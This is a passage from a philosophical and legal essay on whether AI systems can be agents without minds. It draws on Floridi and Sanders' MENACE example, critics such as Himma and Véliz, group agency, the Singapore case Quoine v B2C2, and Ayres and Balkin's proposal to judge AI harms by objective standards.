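Larghi and Datteri (2023), in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, describe an explanation that fits neither end very well. John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might suppose that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan, or that it turned the sound of his voice into the wrong text and then searched for that text. The second explanation involves something like inner representations, but no beliefs or desires. Larghi and Datteri think ordinary users may reason this way,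 a possibility they leave for experiments to test. If they do, people can treat a machine as something that takes in requests and acts on them without treating it as an intentional agent. John may still shout "You didn't understand me!", but he may mean it no more literally than people do when they say the car doesn't want to start.

### What chatbot users say

Surveys about chatbots mostly ask about consciousness. In a 2024 study that Shevlin describes, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and about two thirds gave an answer above zero. That threshold is low enough to include someone who puts the chance at 2% and so thinks ChatGPT almost certainly experiences nothing.

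In a 2025 Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. The chatbot's expressions of sympathy seemed to matter less than behaviour that adapted to the user, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

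"At some point" may include a passing thought, so even this figure doesn't show how many people would stand by the ascription. Acting on a belief at personal risk is better evidence of sincerity. Shevlin's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, sought legal representation for it, and lost his job. Most users take no such risk, and many may not know how seriously they mean what they say. Shevlin thinks it is hard to maintain a playful attitude towards products that developers design to seem human.

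These surveys also provide little evidence about whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to chatbots. Gray and colleagues' results suggest that a user could deny that a chatbot feels anything and still believe that it thinks and plans.

Ascribing a mind to something may also change how people behave toward it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites evidence that humanlike cues in a chatbot's messages can affect users' trust by making them feel that somebody is there. But such cues could also affect trust in other ways, for example because users like friendlier messages better. To isolate the effect of ascribing a mind, an experimenter could keep the replies the same, as Shechtman and Horowitz did. She could tell one group that the chatbot has goals of its own and another that it only predicts text, then compare how often each group follows its advice.

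Merely relying on something clearly doesn't require it to have a mind. Drivers follow satellite navigation down unsuitable lanes without supposing that it wants them to get home. Trusting a chatbot to be honest is different, since honesty seems to involve saying what one believes. Blaming it is also different, if blame implies that it knew better. People may therefore be able to treat a chatbot as an agent by relying on it without ascribing mental states to it, but not by trusting it to be honest or blaming it.

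### From impressions to predictions

Arabic speakers and southern Europeans were mostly judging similar products. Chatbots may behave a little differently in Arabic, but otherwise the difference in their judgments must come from the people. A theory that a system has beliefs whenever people are inclined to say so would imply that the same model has beliefs in Lisbon but not in Cairo.

Interpretivists instead judge an ascription by how well it explains the behaviour, which a majority can overestimate or underestimate. For example, a viewer of the triangle film who sees the large triangle as a bully might guess the next scene quite well, because the film-makers had a bully in mind. But if someone edited the picture to move the door to the other side of the house, the triangle would still go to where the door used to be. The ascription works for that fixed sequence of movements but fails when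 the scene changes.

The same standard helps assess an argument by Cappelen and Dever, who infer ChatGPT's mental states from everyday observation. According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever hold that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that an impression doesn't become true by lasting. But each further question could show that an ascription is wrong, so one that has survived hundreds of varied questions is better tested than a first impression. An interpretivist should therefore care less about how many users think a chatbot believes something than about whether ascribing the belief helps users predict what the chatbot will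 do next.

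## A matchbox learner and a trading program: agents without minds in ethics and law

Some philosophers and lawyers think that an agent doesn't need mental states in ethics and law, even though blame matters most there and blaming a chatbot may imply that it knew better. If a hospital's software gives a patient the wrong drug, the drug harms her whether or not the software has mental states, and somebody has to do something about it.

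Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, made the best-known case for what they call "mind-less morality". They held that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of detail at which one describes it.

### Three ways of watching a pile of matchboxes

A level of abstraction is a set of features that an observer chooses to record, each with a range of possible values. Someone buying a used car might record its price and the number of previous owners, while a mechanic records the state of the engine. Both describe the same car correctly, but a question about the pistons makes sense only at the mechanic's level.

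At a given level, Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

None of these mentions a belief or a desire. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, classifies some examples as they would appear on thirty seconds of video:

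| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice, a human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

His main example is MENACE, a machine that learns noughts and crosses, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it might have to play from. Positions that are mirror images or rotations share a box. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. An operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and makes the move it stands for. If MENACE loses, the operator throws away the beads taken out during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one extra bead of the same colour, and after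 a win, with three extra.

Suppose a box holds two beads each for the centre, a corner and a side, so the chance of playing the centre is 2/6, or 33%. If MENACE plays the centre and wins, the box then has five centre beads out of nine, and the chance rises to 56%. If it next plays the centre and loses, the box has four out of eight, and the chance falls to 50%. After enough games, MENACE stops losing. It learns from the results of whole games, so Butlin would probably count it as a minimal agent too.

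Floridi asks what three observers would conclude about MENACE. The first watches a single game. She sees MENACE respond to its opponent and make moves she can't predict, so it is interactive and autonomous, but she has no evidence that its way of choosing ever changes. At her level it isn't an agent. The second watches a long tournament and sees the play improve, so at his level MENACE is also adaptable, and therefore an agent. The third opens the boxes and finds that the rule has always been to pick a bead at random from the right box, and that only the number of beads has changed. At her level MENACE isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

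A neuroscientist who could record every connection in a child's brain might find that learning changes the connections according to fixed laws. The reasoning behind this last verdict would then imply that the child isn't adaptable, and so isn't an agent. If that seems wrong, opening the matchboxes shouldn't disqualify MENACE either.

Floridi applies the same reasoning to commercial software. Users can't normally read the code, so the suitable level of abstraction is one that hides it, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. A company could therefore end its program's agency, at least for programmers, by publishing the code. This would be very strange if agency were a fact about the program alone. On List's view, a programmer who read the code would lose only some of her evidence that the program is an agent, whereas on Floridi's there is no fact about whether it is one until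 she has picked a level.

### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

Floridi argues that people always choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. A mechanic who described a car by its previous owners, for example, would be using a level that doesn't help to repair it. This is his answer to the worry that "agent" might mean whatever an observer likes if she can make an agent appear or disappear by changing levels. Floridi and Sanders (2004) discuss this worry as relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*.

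For moral agency, Floridi wants a level of abstraction at which an ordinary human being qualifies. He counts any agent as a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. He then imagines two hospital carers, H and W, one a person and the other a machine. Both respond to the patient's condition, vary what they do and revise their methods in light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. At this level nobody can tell which carer is human, so Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

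But requiring that a human being qualify doesn't select this level. A level that also recorded whether H meant to kill the patient would still count the human as an agent, and might exclude the machine. Floridi leaves intentions out because he thinks observing them would take some kind of privileged access to the agent's mind. The rats at the lever are a counterexample, since experimenters found out a good deal about whether they pressed for the sake of the food without any such access. Researchers have even edited something like a plan inside the Sokoban player. This evidence is fallible, but the evidence that a system adapts is fallible too.

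A better, more practical argument is that the hospital has to stop H before anyone finds out what, if anything, H intended. Floridi and Sanders therefore separate accountability from responsibility. In their sense, an agent is responsible if it is open to praise or blame. To be accountable, it need only be a source of good or evil whose actions others can assess. Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent, and points out that nobody scolds an app. But people can still monitor, modify, disconnect or delete such an agent.

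A matchbox learner could control a morphine pump. Each box would stand for a patient's condition and each bead for a dose, and the operator would add beads whenever the patient stopped complaining. Heavily sedated patients don't complain, so the pump might learn to give dangerous doses. Its engineers could set an hourly limit on the dose. Floridi and Sanders call such a limit a threshold, and on their account an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A single overdose would therefore make the pump evil, and the engineers should repair it or switch it off.

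They should do the same if a pump without matchboxes gives an overdose because a valve sticks, and nobody would call that pump evil. In the learning pump, however, nobody made or overlooked a faulty part. The engineer, the operator and the hospital may each have behaved reasonably. Floridi and Sanders are right to resist the conclusion that nothing went morally wrong, which someone might draw if they insist on tracing every wrong to a guilty human. But we can say that the outcome was bad, and that the pump must not go on working like this, without calling it a moral agent.

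Another risk is that designers escape responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply from 2008, compares the user's view of a program with the designer's. In the simplest case, the program follows a table that lists what to do in each situation, and it cannot alter the table. A user might mistake the program for a human being, but its designer could not. The reply concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the program can rewrite its whole table, the designer remains strongly responsible, because she chose to release a program that could do so.

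### Can something that feels nothing do wrong?

In 2009, the philosopher Kenneth Himma rejected the idea that something without a mind can be a moral agent. He defended what he took to be the standard account, on which a moral agent can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules at least in clear cases. He thought these abilities all require consciousness. He also held that even ordinary agency requires mental states that cause the agent's actions, a view close to Davidson's.

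Himma and Floridi disagree partly about words. For Himma, being subject to moral standards means being answerable for meeting them, so an agent that is accountable but can't be responsible makes no sense. Floridi deliberately separates accountability from responsibility. If both agree that the morphine pump did harm, that it deserves no blame and that somebody must fix it, it's hard to find a hospital decision that depends on which of them is right.

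When a machine seems to deliberate, they disagree about more than words. Suppose a language agent that allocates a hospital's beds writes out the case for each patient, cites the rule that the sickest come first, and follows it against the wishes of a rich donor. Himma would say that without consciousness it only appears to understand the rule. He then has to explain what experience adds to applying the rule correctly in case after case, as he does with the question of whether belief requires consciousness.

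In 2021, Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. She compared them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like people but have no experiences. In her view, understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing what pain is like. A system that feels nothing can assign numbers to a list of values, but it can't act for moral reasons because nothing on the list matters to it.

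Véliz's argument explains better than Himma's why experience should matter to morality in particular. But it isn't obvious how much experience is needed. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can still understand that they shouldn't hurt others. Véliz could say that they know fear, grief and disappointment and can work out the rest. If so, moral understanding can extend beyond what a person has felt, and it is unclear why it can't extend further. Her argument also concerns only moral agency, so a system to which nothing matters in her sense might still have beliefs and pursue a goal.

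### Companies as agents

Companies are the most familiar agents that have no experiences of their own. They sign contracts, own buildings and pay fines. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, which suggests that a company is more than a name for the people in it.

In a small version of their argument, three directors must decide whether to fit a guard to a machine. They agree that they should fit it if and only if the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

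| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Fit the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers contradict each other, even though each director's own answers are consistent. To act on reasons it can defend, the company has to overrule the majority on at least one question. One way is to vote only on the first two questions and accept the conclusion their answers imply. The company then fits the guard, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. An inspector who wants to predict what the company will do should ask what it has concluded, since a poll of the directors would mislead her.

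List and Pettit thought that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. They also thought a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They did not require the group itself to have feelings.

The example of companies counts against Himma and Véliz, but it gives Floridi and Sanders only limited support, because List and Pettit's companies are not mindless. They have states that play the part of belief and desire, which is why it makes sense to argue with a company or to say that it should have known better. It makes no sense to argue with a pendulum clock, which also lacks consciousness but has no such states. Véliz can also reply that every company contains people who know what pain is like and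 can tell the board. A company run entirely by language agents would be a harder test, because it might contain nobody who knows what pain is like.

### Agency as something that people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency arises in social interaction, when one party treats another as answerable for something. They think nearly everyone in this dispute mistakenly looks for agency in a single system. On their account, whether something has agency can vary with the observer and the legal setting, so it makes no sense to say that AI models have "more" of it each year.

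An anthropologist can learn partly from grammar whom a community treats as an agent, and when. In Samoan and some other languages, speakers can mark the word for a boy who threw a rock differently from the word for a boy who fell. English speakers can easily hide who did something, for instance by saying that mistakes were made.

Timaite and Castelle also point out that companies can benefit from the word "agent". If a company persuades the public that its model acts by itself, people may blame the opaque network for the harm it does instead of the company that built and sold it. They make a similar criticism of actor-network theory, a school of sociology that the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found. In this theory, anything that makes a difference is an actor, including a hammer or a door closer, which makes it easy to overlook the person using the hammer.

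The warning is good and applies to Floridi and Sanders, even though they carefully separate accountability from blame. But the social view goes too far as a general theory of agency. Whether the Sokoban player has chosen a route before it moves doesn't depend on how anybody treats it. And if agency consisted only in being treated as an agent, nobody could treat something as an agent by mistake, but people surely did when they put animals on trial in the Middle Ages.

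The view is much more plausible for legal agency, which a person has only because someone authorised her and the law recognises the arrangement. The law mostly does not give software the same status. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This description is hard to apply when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew and only a program was present.

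### Ether at 250 times its price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened in Singapore on 19 April 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, an English company, traded there using a program that its director Maxime Boonen had written almost entirely himself.

B2C2's program calculated a price for ether from the twenty best orders on the exchange, excluding very small ones. With too few orders, it could not have calculated a price and would have stopped, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which he called a deep price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

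Quoine had a program too, which copied prices from other exchanges and placed most of the orders that kept the market going. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. It could no longer read the outside prices, so it stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin, and over six days the existing orders ran out. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With hardly any orders left, the exchange's software calculated that these customers might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was soon B2C2's fallback price.

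In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Nobody at either company knew about the trades at the time. Quoine noticed them the next day and cancelled them all. Its terms said that a completed order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the law needed somebody's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake, thinking they would pay something near the market price. But a mistake by one side doesn't normally undo a contract unless the other side knew about it. Otherwise, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming to have misunderstood it.

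The judges explained this with *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. If the trainer merely assumed that the oats were old, he was bound by the contract, even if the farmer noticed his assumption and kept quiet. But if he thought the farmer was promising him old oats, and the farmer knew this, there was no contract because they had never agreed on the same thing.

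In Singapore, a contract is void if the seller actually knew of a mistake about a basic term. Under a more flexible rule from equity, a branch of law, a court may set the contract aside if the seller ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on knowledge on the seller's side, and in this case the seller's side consisted of a program running by itself.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley found for B2C2. He compared the trading programs to a robot assembling a car and to a kitchen blender, which do what someone has set them to do and have no mind of their own. He therefore looked at what Boonen had in mind when writing the program, and neither he nor the other judges asked what the program knew.

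On appeal, four of the five judges agreed. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that they included a former Chief Justice of Australia. They had no difficulty accepting that programs had made the contracts. A car park's ticket machine makes contracts with drivers while its owner is asleep, and insurers are bound by policies that their software issues. The question of knowledge was harder. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where B2C2 would certainly have noticed that something was wrong. The majority called this artificial, because the companies had chosen to trade through programs so that they wouldn't have to meet.

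Instead, the majority worked backwards from the program's output. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer set it to do, so a court can ask why he set it to do that. The majority's one change to Thorley's test was to count the programmer's knowledge up to the moment of the contract, because he might learn of other people's mistakes after finishing the program and leave it running to profit from them. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to exploit this.

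Boonen passed this test because he never thought there was a real chance that anyone would buy at the fallback price, and he knew nothing about the passwords. He had set the fallback at a very high number, then reduced it to 50 and later to 10, knowing that the program would quote it if the exchange ran out of orders. Thorley had called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, although the appeal judges rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

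Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, dissented on the question of mistake. He thought the law should adapt to computerised trading by asking what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded if he had known what was happening in the market at the time. Such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times too high could only come from a fundamental error. Mance would therefore have let the trades be undone.

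The majority's test has the advantage of examining real reasons, which Boonen could explain in court. But they were his reasons for keeping a program running, and he had formed them before the mistake existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal quotes two commentators, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who complained that this expects the programmer to be a Nostradamus. They also saw a danger in counting only knowledge at the moment of the trade, since any company could then escape the law of mistake by letting a program do its trading. Mance's test avoids both problems because it doesn't require anybody, human or machine, to have known anything. However, traders who rely on automatic deals would be less sure that a deal is final, and Quoine's rule that completed orders were irreversible was meant to give them that certainty.

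### When nobody wrote the rule

Thorley expected the law to develop further once computers could be said to have minds of their own, and the majority based their reasoning on deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count when a less predictable system makes the contract.

"Deterministic" is an imprecise word for the difference, though. The majority used it to mean both that the same input always gives the same output and that a program does just what its programmer decided. The first can be true without the second. A trained neural network with fixed weights can give exactly the same output every time, even though nobody wrote the rule it follows and nobody can predict what it will do with an unusual input. MENACE, by contrast, picks beads at random, but anyone who counts them knows the chance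 of every move and how that chance came about.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a network by rewarding it for making money, and the network had learned that when orders run out, forced buyers will pay almost anything. Nobody would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so asking the developers why they chose it would get no answer. On the majority's test, B2C2 would probably keep the bitcoin unless somebody had studied the network's behaviour and let it carry on. That gives companies a reason not to study how their networks behave. If a human trader at B2C2 had spotted the forced buyers and raised the price, a court could have treated his knowledge as the company's. If a network replaced him, the company would no longer have that knowledge in the eyes of the law.

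A representationalist might search the network for knowledge of the mistake. Probes might find a state that tracks forced buyers and raises the price when they appear. That would be fair evidence that the network had information about other people's predicament and used it, but weaker evidence that it knew they had made a mistake. A court would also need a rule that made such a state count as the company's knowledge, which no experiment can supply.

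### Risky agents without intentions

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should stop looking for intentions in such cases. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. Current AI programs, they argued, don't have intentions as people do, so these rules could leave victims with nobody to sue. They suggested treating the programs as risky agents without intentions and judging them by objective standards. The law already applies such standards to people: it can presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions, require reasonable care whatever they were thinking, or make them pay for harm even without fault. Since a program has no money and can't be deterred, the duty falls on those who design, supply and use it.

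Ayres and Balkin applied this to defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The rule protects people who might otherwise be too frightened to discuss public affairs. A language model can't be frightened, so Ayres and Balkin would compare a model that makes up a criminal accusation to a badly designed product, and ask whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent this. For copyright, they would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of copying, instead of arguing about each output separately.

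A Georgia court ruled on such a fabrication in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and partly because Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI had been careless or had known of the falsehood. It looked for fault in the company, not in ChatGPT. California went further with a statute that took effect in January 2026. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, those who developed, modified or used the system can't argue in their defence that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Timaite and Castelle would presumably welcome this, since it removes one benefit of calling a product an agent.

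Objective standards serve some purposes of the law very well. They can help victims get compensation, make companies more careful and stop companies from reducing their duties by replacing an employee with a program. But they wouldn't necessarily have changed the result in Singapore. A court asking who had failed to take reasonable care might equally have blamed Boonen for his fallback price or Quoine for forgetting the passwords.

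Ayres and Balkin don't need the premise that programs lack intentions. A careless driver has beliefs and desires, but the rule that she must pay for the damage doesn't depend on them. The same rule would apply to an AI system with a mind. This is the best legal support for the view that mental states are unnecessary for agency, but it shows only that some legal decisions don't depend on them.

Other decisions do depend on mental states. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a car has done 30,000 miles when it has done 90,000. An objective standard can get the customer her money back, but fraud requires that somebody meant to deceive her. If the dealer had no idea what the chatbot was saying, convicting him would punish carelessness as if it were dishonesty. Her refund wouldn't depend on whether the chatbot itself deceived her or only made an error. But an engineer deciding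 whether to correct one database entry or take the whole system out of service would want to know whether the chatbot had represented the true mileage while stating the false one.
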